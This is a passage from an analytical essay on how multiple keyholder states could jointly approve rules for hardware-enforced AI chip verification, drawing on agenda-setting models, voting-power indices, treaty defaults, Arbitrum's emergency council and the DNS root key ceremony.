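Another defense is to keep each approver's private key inside its own tamper-resistant processor. The processor would number or time-stamp every update and extension it signed, and would refuse to sign two that conflicted. Petrie and Aarne note that ordinary records are not enough for this, because a signature proves that a keyholder signed something, but proving that it did not sign something else requires evidence from every device that holds its key. The detailed design of such a processor remains a research question.

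The keyholders could also borrow from Microsoft's CCF, the framework whose ledger gives members receipts for recorded votes. If a chip accepted an extension only with a receipt from a shared ledger, State B would have to record its secret extension where all the others could read it. This defense depends on the ledger's enclaves, because a state that extracted their signing key could forge the receipt.

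Owners could also try to return to an old version. State B might install the stricter rule, have its chips attest to it, and then reinstall the old rule. Rollback protection prevents this by making a chip reject any version older than the newest one it has run.

But rollback protection creates a smaller problem, because parties that have updated can't go back if others haven't. Suppose the old rule has 60 days left when the parties sign its replacement. If State A updates on the first day and State B waits until the last, only State B can break the new rule for almost two months. A common start date would help. Every chip could install the update in advance but keep applying the old rule until that date, when the old rule would expire.

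### A state that has escaped the rules

The most dangerous refusal might come from a state that no longer has to follow the rules itself. Aarne and Petrie imagine a state that secretly finds a flaw in flexHEG devices and uses it to free a large number of its own chips from their restrictions. If the others also need that state's signature, it can use its veto against them.

If a state has escaped the limits, every fallback leaves its rivals at a disadvantage. If the old rules stay in force, its rivals remain under limits that it can ignore. If the chips lock when the rules expire, its refusal to agree shuts down everyone's chips except its own. A majority can prevent the shutdown by extending the rules, but this keeps the rivals under the same limits. Reverting to a baseline would probably restrict them even more.

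With a 4-of-5 rule, the other four could change the limits without the escaped state. They could do the same under a clause that let them suspend a member after finding evidence of tampering. But either arrangement would also let four states act together against an innocent fifth, which the veto was supposed to prevent. A suspended state would claim to be innocent, and the evidence against it might come from intelligence agencies unwilling to reveal their sources.

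Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of such an escape could make enforceable rulesets unacceptable to many important states. They think an agreement based only on verification is probably more stable. Under such an agreement, State A can abandon the limits the same day it catches State B cheating, but if State A's chips enforced the rules, it would first have to find its own way around them.

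Aarne and Petrie support this view with a simple model of two rival blocs. Suppose each bloc values winning an AI race about 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power, and the first to cheat would have at most a 75 percent chance of winning. A perceived risk of catastrophe of around 10 percent could then be enough to keep both in the agreement. The model leaves out a great deal, including other states and partial violations, but its result depends heavily on how much of a head start cheating gives. They add that enforceable rules would be better if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking them, which they did not consider plausible in 2025.

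This is a reason for the five keyholders to keep verification separate from control of the chips. With that separation, a veto over queries can still do harm by leaving the others uninformed, but it can't keep their data centers locked while State B's continue to run.

### Accepting the veto, with a baseline underneath

Some people might want any major power to be able to stop AI development everywhere. Aarne and Petrie set out the case for this view. Advanced AI could affect the whole world, and might even threaten human survival, so it may be reasonable to require the continuing consent of every major stakeholder. A group that could block the system by withholding consent might also use that leverage to obtain better safety measures or a fairer distribution of the benefits.

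The argument holds only if stopping is the safer outcome. If the chips also run hospitals and power grids, a shutdown could do great harm, and a government could threaten one over an unrelated trade dispute. Aarne and Petrie therefore think the idea would be more feasible if the parties could separate research chips from those that run existing AI services. A veto would then stop new research, while the services continued under a restricted set of rules.

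This case for the veto doesn't carry over well to verification queries. When a party blocks a query, everyone can continue training without being able to check on one another, whereas blocking training at least makes everyone stop.

The restricted rules would be a baseline ruleset, built into the device, which takes effect when the current rules expire. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, because it would protect some uses of the chip from any later vote. For instance, a small cluster with limited network bandwidth might be free to run anything, and a model that the authorities once approved as safe could keep running forever.

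A generous baseline would make both unanimity and majority voting easier to accept. A deadlock would do less harm, so the parties might not need a separate procedure for extensions. A state that lost a vote could let the new rules expire and return to the baseline. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would satisfy a major power for long, since the baseline would keep it out of frontier AI research.

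It is hard to choose how much the baseline should allow. If it allows too much, an owner can ignore the rules and do dangerous work under it. If it allows too little, falling back on it is nearly as bad as a lock. An even more awkward problem, which Petrie and Aarne identify, is that the parties can't force owners to repair a permanent baseline. If it turns out to have a security flaw, owners who benefit can decline the patch. Petrie and Aarne consider the whole idea too difficult for early versions of flexHEG.

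A verification system could use a much simpler baseline. If the five keyholders failed to renew their other queries, each enclave could continue to report once a quarter whether any training run had exceeded 10^27 operations, along with an attestation of its code. Refusing everything else would then not let State B hide a very large run. The flaw that Petrie and Aarne describe would still apply, since nobody could update a permanent query.

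### Defaults in existing treaties

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an arms-control treaty, a member state that suspects another of cheating can request a short-notice challenge inspection. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council (31 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

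The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, has the opposite default. An inspection needs at least 30 votes from a 51-member council, so an accused state could block one if 22 members voted no, abstained or stayed away. Under the chemical-weapons rule, it would need 31 members to oppose the inspection.

The five keyholders could apply the chemical-weapons default to queries they had written and reviewed in advance. State A could request a query from an agreed list, and it would run unless four keyholders objected within a day. This would be much too risky for a new query, since an inattentive keyholder would in effect approve code it had never read. A favorable default also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it, as no state requested a challenge inspection in the chemical-weapons convention's first 25 years.

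The "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed the usual effect of a Security Council veto. The deal suspended UN sanctions on Iran. Under Resolution 2231, if a participant in the deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a new resolution within 30 days to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, and Russia or China could not use a veto to protect Iran.

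Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025. The resolution to continue the relief received four votes on September 19, five short of the nine it needed, so nobody had to veto it, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Russia and China rejected the move as legally invalid, so the default determined what the resolution's text required but did not ensure that every state would comply. A US attempt in 2020 had failed because most Council members said the United States had lost the right to trigger the snapback by leaving the deal.

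A verification system could apply the same idea to detailed disclosure. The parties might suspend the biological query in return for State B's cooperation, but a credible report of a violation would restore it in 30 days unless all five agreed to keep it suspended. State A could then guarantee its return by refusing to sign. If State B couldn't switch off the enclaves, they would restore the query automatically, which would avoid some of the dispute over compliance that followed the Iran vote. The agreement would have to specify in advance who could make such a report and what would count as credible.

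### Emergency changes

Some changes can't wait for a long negotiation, such as when a query turns out to leak private data or someone finds a way to forge a keyholder's signature. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, wants chips to accept new rules as often as every ten minutes, partly so that governments could respond to an AI catastrophe. An emergency procedure lowers the threshold or removes the delay, but keeping it from becoming the ordinary way of changing the rules is difficult. The usual safeguards are to limit the scope of emergency changes and to have them expire.

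Arbitrum, a blockchain network built on Ethereum, has a fast procedure for security emergencies. Holders of its ARB token vote on changes to its software. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* says that a major change normally takes at least 42 days, including the vote and several waiting periods. In a security emergency, nine of the twelve members of an elected Security Council can carry out any software upgrade immediately. They must publish a full explanation afterward, and token holders can vote to restrict or abolish the council's powers.

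Four members can block an emergency action because the other eight are one short of the threshold. The constitution therefore recommends that no organization have more than three people on the council, so that none can control or veto its decisions.

The council can certainly act quickly. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) reports that it completed one upgrade about two hours after learning of a flaw. It used its powers at least three times in 2026, with very different effects:

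| Month | Emergency action | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| April | Froze about 30,766 ether linked to a theft from Kelp DAO | Token holders voted to release it, but a court order restricted the transfer |
| May | Blocked one specific command that could have disabled major votes | A permanent repair was to follow in a later software update |
| October | Froze about 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB after a theft from Binance | A vote on release was still under way in early December |

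The May action was the narrowest. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) for May 24, anyone could have sent a message that removed the voting system's ability to carry out major changes. The council added a single check that rejected that exact message. The fix took almost three days from the first warning, though members signed and executed the transaction within 40 minutes of receiving the finished version. They had time to be careful because any such message would have waited in a seven-day queue.

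In April, the council used a much broader power to freeze the stolen ether that had reached Arbitrum, part of a theft that The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) puts at $292 million. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) for April 21, the council temporarily added a function that could send a transaction as if it came from someone else's address, used it to move the ether out of the thief's reach, and then removed it, all in one indivisible operation.

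Most people who replied to the announcement supported the rescue, but several were uneasy about the method. One called the scope of the council's power "effectively unlimited", and another asked what would stop the council from using it in a less clear-cut case. They called for published criteria, limits and expiry dates. The council had removed the function at once, but nothing prevented nine members from adding it again. In October, the council used a temporary change of the same kind to freeze the assets stolen from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange.

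Undoing a freeze has taken much longer than imposing one. In May, token holders voted by about 91 percent to release the Kelp DAO funds, but The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports that a court had already restricted the transfer because of claims by creditors with earlier judgments related to North Korea. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) describes a similar delay after the October freeze, in a case that also involved an injunction. The vote on returning the assets was due to close on December 4, and if it passed, Binance would have to wait at least 18 more days. It could therefore recover them about eight weeks after the freeze at the earliest.

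Arbitrum's record suggests that twelve people can approve an urgent change within hours, but they all want the network to survive, whereas rival states might disagree about whether an emergency exists. The record also shows that a temporary change can have lasting effects. The altered software was in place for only a moment, but the money stayed frozen by default until a slower process released it. The constitution sets no time limit on the council's emergency actions.

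ENS DAO, the organization that runs the Ethereum Name Service, which gives blockchain addresses readable names, uses a much narrower design. Its *security council* page states that the council can cancel proposals that have passed but are malicious or violate the organization's constitution, but can't propose or amend anything. Even this limited power could create a deadlock, because anyone who took over the council could cancel every proposal, including one to abolish the council. ENS DAO therefore lets anyone remove the council's power after two years.

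The five keyholders could follow the narrower model and treat emergency pauses differently from emergency disclosures. A pause is usually reversible, because the data remain in place and the query can run later, but nobody can take back an answer once State A has read it. Any two keyholders might therefore be able to pause a query for 14 days, while an urgent new query would still need four signatures and have to come from a list the parties had reviewed in advance.

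State B could abuse the pause by suspending the compute query just as it started a forbidden training run. To prevent this, the enclave should keep recording usage during the pause, and the next answer should cover the missing days. The same two keyholders should also need a normal vote to renew the pause. Otherwise they could permanently remove a query by suspending it every two weeks, without the two additional signatures that the ordinary rule requires.

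Replacing a compromised key needs its own procedure, since the normal one may depend on the signatures that someone has learned to forge. Each keyholder could register a backup key in advance, based on a different kind of mathematics, and keep it offline. If cryptographers broke the main scheme, the enclaves would accept the backup keys only for installing new signing keys, so nobody could use the emergency to rewrite a query.

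## Whether joint approval decentralizes the power to set rules

The argument that joint approval decentralizes power over the rules starts from the requirement that several keyholders approve every change. No keyholder can change a rule alone, so it seems to follow that no party controls the rules.

A well-built system can satisfy both premises. The first requires an effective threshold of at least two, because otherwise one controller commands enough keys to act alone. The second requires that nobody can load a query into the enclaves without joint approval.

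If both hold, State A can't measure State B's largest training run by repeatedly editing the limit in the compute query, and State B can't quietly delete a query it dislikes. Neither state has to trust a single inspectorate with the power to edit queries. Bluemke and colleagues suggest more broadly that tools for verifying computations could enable new checks and balances and a fairer distribution of power.

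Joint approval means that no party controls the rules in the sense that none can dictate them alone. The parties may still not share the power to decide what the rules contain. Suppose State A drafts twenty rule changes over ten years, and four of the five keyholders approve each one. State A then wrote every query in force, even though each change needed other keyholders' approval.

A defender of joint approval would reply that State A could write only what the others would sign, so their preferences shaped the text too. A party can also demand something in return for its approval. Bluemke and colleagues describe a group of data owners that joins an AI project only if the developer shares information about safety and accidents. How far the power to refuse shapes a rule depends on who writes the proposals and what happens after a refusal.

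### Who writes the proposal

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied a similar problem in local government. An official such as a school superintendent, called the agenda setter, proposes a budget, and residents vote yes or no. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level fixed by law. The agenda setter wants to spend as much as possible and knows how everyone will vote.

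Their model applies to a disclosure rule. Suppose the rule is set on a scale from 0, where nothing leaves the system, to 10, where full details of every training run leave it. The current rule is at 2. Three approvers prefer 4, 6 and 8, and a drafter without a key prefers 10. Each approver signs any proposal that is at least as close to its preferred level as the current rule is.

The approver at 4 is two steps from the current rule, so it accepts anything up to 6. The approver at 6 is four steps away and accepts anything up to 10, as does the approver at 8. The drafter can therefore get 10 if two of the three must sign, but only 6 if all three must.

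| Who drafts | Result under 2-of-3 | Result under 3-of-3 |
|---|---|---|
| The approver who prefers 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The approver who prefers 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The approver who prefers 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The outside drafter, who prefers 10 | 10 | 6 |

Under 2-of-3, whoever drafts gets exactly what it wants. The approvers, their preferences and the number of signatures are the same in all four rows, but the result ranges from 4 to 10. (The approver at 6 is indifferent between 2 and 10. If it refused whenever it was indifferent, the drafter could offer 9.9.)

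When approval must be unanimous, the most reluctant approver lowers the outside drafter's result from 10 to 6 without drafting anything, so the defender is right that refusal can shape a rule. But that approver still ends up two steps from the level it wanted, no better off than before.

Romer and Rosenthal found that a worse fallback gives the agenda setter more power. If the current rule expired and left no disclosure, the approver who prefers a level of 4 would accept anything up to 8 to avoid that outcome, so the drafter could get 8 even if approval had to be unanimous. If the fallback were 4, that approver would veto any change. An expiry date therefore helps whoever drafts the replacement, if the approvers want at least some disclosure.

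They also show that voters can be better off when the agenda setter is allowed to impose a small tax without asking them. Suppose the drafter could raise disclosure from 2 to 3 alone, and would do so after a refusal. The approvers would then compare each proposal with 3 instead of 2. The approver at 4 would accept nothing above 5, so the final result under unanimity would fall from 6 to 5. Requiring approval for every small change can therefore strengthen the drafter by making refusal worse for the approvers.

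One remedy is to let every keyholder draft proposals. Romer and Rosenthal attribute the agenda setter's power to the lack of competing proposals. With open competition, majority voting would settle at the middle approver's preferred level, 6. The five keyholders could require a vote on any proposal one of them submits and let the others offer amendments.

The right to draft is less useful to a party that lacks the expertise to use it. Writing the biological query takes people who know how data centers store training data and how to recognize genetic sequences in it. State A's laboratory has such people, and the civil-society body's one programmer can't match their expertise. The parties could fund a shared drafting office that turns any keyholder's request into code, though its director would then decide which requests came first.

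Approvers also need to understand what they are accepting. In the unanimous case, the drafter stops at 6 because it knows that the approver at 4 can tell 6 from 10. Lupia (1992) modeled public votes on legislation where one party controls the proposal and voters have incomplete information. Under certain conditions, any uncertainty leaves voters with a choice between the current policy and that party's favorite. Similarly, a drafter gains nothing by offering a moderate query if approvers can't recognize it as moderate.

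### Proposals in sequence

A drafter who can make several proposals can do even better. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) concluded that, in some circumstances, controlling the agenda alone appears to be enough to control a group's decision. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can work even when the voters anticipate it.

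One of their examples has four possible policies, here called W, X, Y and Z. Suppose each is a package of queries and disclosure rules. Z is in force, and two of three approvers must agree to any change. Only the drafter may propose changes, and it has three rounds before a deadline.

| Party | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter | W | X | Y | Z |
| Approver 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
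| Approver 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Approver 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

The drafter proposes Y, then X, then W, and all three pass. In the last round, if X is in force, the drafter proposes W, which approvers 1 and 3 prefer to X. If Y is in force, the drafter proposes X, which approvers 1 and 2 prefer to Y. Passing X in the second round therefore leads to W, while rejecting it leads to X. Because approvers 1 and 3 prefer W to X, they vote for X in the second round.

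If the approvers refused Y in the first round, the drafter would have two more rounds, enough to move from Z to Y to X. Approvers 1 and 3 would rather end at W than at X, so they sign Y. The system ends at W, although all three approvers prefer Z, the package they started with. Nobody misled them, and every change had the required signatures.

Ali and colleagues prove that the drafter always gets its favorite result, given enough rounds, if for every other policy there is an alternative that both the drafter and a majority prefer. Side payments ensure that such alternatives exist under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto, and the drafter then needs no more rounds than there are voters. With a 4-of-5 threshold, a drafter that could attach money or chip exports to its proposals would need at most five rounds.

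The result holds only if one party controls all the proposals and the parties know one another's preferences. It doesn't generally hold when the parties disagree along only one or two dimensions, so the keyholders have a reason to vote on disclosure separately from trade and aid. Ali and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that the drafter's power is severely limited when negotiations can continue indefinitely, and they note that a drafter would gain by inventing a deadline.

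Requiring all three to sign would also have stopped the drafter in the example. Approver 1 likes Z best and would refuse every change, so Z would stay in force. Unanimity protects against a dominant drafter, but it also makes an obsolete rule harder to replace.

### How much power each key carries

A party's share of the keys is a poor guide to its voting power. The Banzhaf index, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this power by counting swings. A party has a swing in each group that can approve a change with that party but not without it. A party's index is its share of all parties' swings.

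Suppose State A controls the developers' association as well as its own key, so it has two of the five keys. State B, the bloc of smaller states and the civil-society body have one each. These four controllers can cast 16 combinations of yes and no votes.

At a threshold of three, eight combinations approve the change. State A has a swing in six of them, when one or two other parties join it. When all three join, they have enough keys without State A. Each other party has two swings, one when it joins only State A and one when it joins the other two parties without State A. State A therefore has 6 of the 12 swings.

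At a threshold of four, only four combinations approve the change, and State A has a swing in all of them. Each other state has a swing in two, so State A has 4 of the 10 swings.

| Threshold | State A's Banzhaf index | Index of each other party | Approvals State A could undo by refusing | Failures State A could reverse by approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 50% | 17% | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
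| 4-of-5 | 40% | 20% | 4 of 4 | 4 of 12 |
| 5-of-5 | 25% | 25% | 1 of 1 | 1 of 15 |

With 40 percent of the keys, State A has half the voting power at 3-of-5 but no veto, because the other three parties can approve a change without it. At 4-of-5, its share of voting power falls to 40 percent, but it gains a veto. The voting power index combines the power to block changes with the power to pass them, which the last two columns show separately. Raising the threshold from three to four increases the share of otherwise successful proposals State A can block from three-quarters to all, but reduces the share of failed proposals it can rescue from three-quarters to a third.

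This supports part of the defender's case, since a higher threshold makes it harder for State A to pass what it wants. But it also makes it harder for the other parties to pass anything. The power to refuse spreads most evenly as the threshold rises.

The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is unrealistic for rivals. It also does not account for who wrote the proposal, and it takes the list of keyholders as given.

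### Who chooses the keyholders and amends the procedure

If the same majority that changes queries can also change the membership, a small group can take over the system by following the rules. Suppose State A still controls two of the five keys and any majority can expel members. If State A persuades the bloc to vote with it, they have the three votes needed to expel State B and the civil-society body. Three keys then remain, and State A holds two of them, so it can expel the bloc without anyone's help.

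The power to amend the voting rule matters just as much. If a query needs five signatures but three keyholders can lower that requirement, those three can pass any query by lowering the requirement first. A service built on Microsoft's CCF has the same weakness if a bare majority can replace its constitution. An amendment should therefore need at least as many approvals as the most protected rule it could weaken.

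A defender could solve both problems by requiring unanimity for changes to the membership and the voting rule. State B could then block its own expulsion, but so could a keyholder that had sold its key. If all the members except the accused decided instead, four of them could again combine against an innocent fifth. The agreement could discourage this by providing that an expelled member's data centers stop answering queries. The other four would then lose the information they wanted from State B, so they would have less reason to expel it without good evidence.

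Someone also has to choose the first keyholders. In Dalrymple's specification for flexHEG chips, control could begin with one state or a few and be shared more widely later, without new chips. A system run by one state could therefore start years before an international agreement. But the founder would choose when to share control and with whom, and early members would vote on later ones. If State A admitted three close allies before State B, those four could outvote State B under a 4-of-5 rule as soon as it joined.

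The founder may have to offer good terms to persuade others to join, especially if they can refuse to install its chips. State B could refuse to join unless the keyholders reconsider every existing rule and keep only those they all approve. A small state that needed the chips would have much less bargaining power.

### Rules about future rules

The parties could limit what later majorities may do. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rules about future rules might make states more willing to accept a system without a veto. Dalrymple's specification would let an update permanently narrow the range of policies the hardware could accept, so that parties can make promises they can't break.

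Some limits are easy to express in code. An enclave could reject any query that returned more than one bit per data center per quarter, even if all five keyholders signed it. State B would then know that no future coalition could use that system to copy its training data, as long as no one could change the limit.

Fairness is much harder to define. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could write a precise technical rule against favoring or harming particular states. For example, a query about every data center that uses a certain chip appears to treat all owners alike, but it singles out State B if only State B uses that chip. Detecting this would take judgment about the world, so a program that inspects the text of a query couldn't do it.

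A ratchet, a simpler kind of limit, lets rules change in only one direction. Aarne and Petrie describe one under which the rules on AI chips could only become more permissive, so no later government could add an abusive requirement, such as making every chip report to it. The designers could get much the same effect by never forcing owners to install updates, since owners would then install only the ones that gave them new options.

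However, nobody could add a necessary restriction either, or force owners to repair a security flaw. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet might suit a system that started out very strict, perhaps after a serious AI accident. The first rules could ban all computations above a moderate size, and later ones could add exceptions for work that proved safe. The original limit would still weaken as algorithms improved, as any fixed compute limit would.

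For verification queries, the parties would have to choose whether the ratchet allowed disclosure only to decrease or only to increase. If disclosure could only decrease, State B would be safe from new intrusions, but the system would gradually become useless as AI development moved away from what the old queries measured. If disclosure could only increase, one badly drafted query would keep releasing data forever. Neither rule seems suitable for the whole system. A fixed limit on the most sensitive outputs, with changes allowed in either direction within it, would give data owners some certainty and still let the parties adapt.

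Permanent limits may also entrench the founders' choices. Suppose State A starts the system alone and permanently forbids queries about how companies run finished models, an area in which its own companies lead. It then gives away four of the five keys and requires unanimity. The keyholders share control over every remaining subject, but they can never approve queries about that one, even if it becomes the main source of danger.

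A defender could reply that a permanent limit is useful because later majorities can't remove it, and that State B might never join without one. This is a good reason to allow some permanent limits, but not to let a founder impose them alone. The parties could require every current member to approve a permanent limit and give each new member a chance to object before joining. They could also have a limit expire after ten years unless all of them renewed it. This would reduce both the entrenchment and the protection, since State B would know exactly when the others could start asking for its data.

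### Power outside the vote

Canetti and colleagues note that it can be hard to tell whether a person who carries out part of a system is acting maliciously. Few people disputed the security proofs for Apple's plan to scan photos, but critics objected that the plan put too much trust in Apple's operators and gave users no way to detect abuse. Similarly, a proof that nobody can forge a keyholder's approval doesn't cover the people who hold much of the power over a verification system but whose work involves no vote.

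The power to set rules includes deciding which machines they cover. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to define which chips are relevant to AI and to keep a register of chip factories, chips and data centers. If that body excluded a new type of chip, a growing share of AI training could escape verification without any change to the queries. Changing the definition of a covered chip should therefore count as a rule change and need the keyholders' approval.

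Manufacturers also have power, because a chip with a hidden flaw could bypass the rules. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a manufacturer had altered 1,000 devices, the chance that at least one would be in the sample is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. If it had altered only 100, the chance would be about 10 percent. Sampling at this rate might be acceptable if cheating required thousands of chips, but Aarne and Petrie warn that stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device.

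Some designs would divide this power as well. One is to check machines from rival manufacturers against each other. In another, each of two rival blocs would build the tamper-resistant enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a reason to make them hard to break. These designs would decentralize implementation, which extra signatures can't do, but they would mainly include states with advanced chip industries. Other states would have to trust the two blocs not to collude.

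Data center operators have a different kind of power because they can switch the machines off, and no number of approvals can make an unwilling operator run a query. Aarne and Petrie treat the ability to refuse as a safeguard, since a chip's user would always know what it was being asked to verify and could decline an illegal request. Under a verification agreement, State B could therefore lose a vote and still refuse to answer, though it would have to accept the consequences.

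Those consequences depend partly on whether a state can manage outside the system. On the disclosure scale, with the current rule at 2 and two of three signatures needed, the outside drafter could get 10 despite the objections of the approver at 4. But this approver might be a state that can make its own chips and would leave if disclosure went above 7. A drafter that wanted to keep the state in the system would then propose 7, which the other two approvers would also accept. The state's ability to leave lowers the result from 10 to 7, although its vote has no effect.

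A state that rents all its computing from abroad cannot make that threat. It might hold the same kind of key as the other approvers but have much less influence over the rules.

Defenders of joint approval can best reply that no institution can remove such differences in power, and that a small state is better off with a vote than without one. They are probably right, but if the differences remain, a count of signatures overstates how evenly the parties share power.

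### Keyholders at the root of the internet

A keyholder can be essential to a process without deciding its rules, as in the shared-key ceremony the internet has used since 2010. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Digital signatures protect it from forged answers, and the chain of signatures starts with one key, the root key signing key. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) operates this key under a contract with ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system.

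PTI keeps the key in hardware security modules at two sites. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, normal use of a module requires three of its seven smart cards. Volunteers called cryptographic officers hold the keys to the deposit boxes that contain the cards. A staff administrator performs most of the steps from a script, and another staff member records any departures. An outside auditor attends, and members of the public may watch.

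The officers don't choose what the key signs. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that Verisign, which maintains the root zone, prepares a file a month or two in advance listing the public keys to be signed for use in the next calendar quarter. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* lists the officers' tasks as bringing their keys, observing the ceremony, offering feedback and attesting to the wider community that it was done properly. A retiring officer, writing in LACNIC's *15 Years Safeguarding the Internet Root*, describes the role as "to witness and validate" that the key is used securely and according to established protocols.

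A separate committee sets the policy for operating the key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Policy Management Authority Charter* (2025) names the chair, the head of PTI and the heads of six ICANN offices, or their representatives, as voting members and gives the officers no seat. A decision needs 75 percent of the votes, or six of eight, and a single rejection forces further discussion. The chair alone decides when to call a vote and whether a topic is suitable for review. The committee writes its own charter, manages its own membership and appoints its own chair.

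The committee controls the agenda, the membership and changes to its own procedure, while the officers can use their cards only to decide whether the key can be used. If five of the seven officers at one site stayed away, the other two could not activate its modules. But the operator would still have a second site, and the cards are in the operator's buildings.

The root began using a new signing key on October 11, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. ICANN announced four days later that the switch had gone as planned, although it was assessing reports that some systems had been affected. The old key is due to be revoked on January 11, 2027.

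The ceremony was designed to prevent secret misuse of the key, so it would be unfair to call it a failure of decentralization. Requiring outsiders to be present makes misuse harder to hide. The officers also have some informal influence, since a public refusal to vouch for a ceremony would embarrass the operator. But it would be a mistake to copy this arrangement for AI verification and say that the keyholders jointly set the rules. To do that, they would need seats on the policy committee and the right to put proposals to a vote.

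### Smaller states, users and the public

Most people and governments affected by a verification system would hold no key. The usual remedies are to let several small states share a key and to give another to civil society.

Sharing a key gives each small state only a little influence. Suppose the bloc has nine members and decides its vote by majority. If the other eight are each equally likely to vote yes or no, one member decides the bloc's vote when they split four to four, which happens 27 percent of the time. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the bloc decides the outcome when the other four keyholders split two to two, which happens 37.5 percent of the time. A small state therefore decides the outcome about 10 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for State A or State B.

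The gap may be reasonable if the large states have most of the data centers and bear most of the risk of disclosure. But a shared key can hide disagreement within the bloc. If the bloc votes five to four for a query, the enclave records one yes, and nothing shows that four governments objected. The bloc could publish its internal votes. It could also split its key so that seven of the nine governments must agree, which would protect the minority but make the bloc more likely to withhold its approval.

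Aarne and Petrie also mention the option of dividing each state's votes among independent representatives who could disagree, but they expect states to force their representatives to vote together. Members of a bloc could face the same pressure if one of them provided most of the others' aid or computing.

If civil society holds a seat, someone must appoint and pay its holder. For the DNS officers, IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* bars anyone from an organization affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, and calls for geographic and cultural diversity. But the operator selects the officers and may dismiss one who fails to attend a ceremony in a given year. They serve as volunteers, with optional support for airfare and accommodation and a stipend. These terms seem adequate for witnesses, but a civil-society body that might have to refuse a query State A wants would need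 more protection.

If the states appointed the body's members, they could choose people who would never withhold approval. If the members appointed their own successors, the body might stop representing anyone else. Independent organizations from several countries could instead elect the members for a fixed term and have the sole power to remove them. Someone would still have to decide which organizations could vote, and a government could create friendly ones to influence the result.

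Funding is easier to protect. If State A paid most of the annual budget, it could threaten to stop. The parties could instead create an endowment at the start. A body that cost $3 million a year would need an endowment of about $75 million, assuming it could spend 4 percent of it annually. That is a small sum for governments building large data centers.

Even an independent body might not represent users well. A query that searches training data could give access to people's private conversations with a chatbot, and those people may live in countries with no keyholder. The civil-society body might also favor wide disclosure to expose dangerous projects, while users might want less of their data examined, and its single vote can't support both positions.

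Defenders of joint approval can fairly argue that giving every affected group a key would make agreement nearly impossible, but groups without keys could still have some influence. The keyholders could publish proposed queries for comment wherever secrecy wasn't essential, and let outside groups put proposals on the agenda. The DNS committee lets anyone post to its mailing list, but its chair decides whether the committee discusses the post. A stronger rule would require the keyholders to vote within 60 days on any proposal supported by, say, 20 governments or 50 independent organizations, and to publish their reasons if they rejected it.
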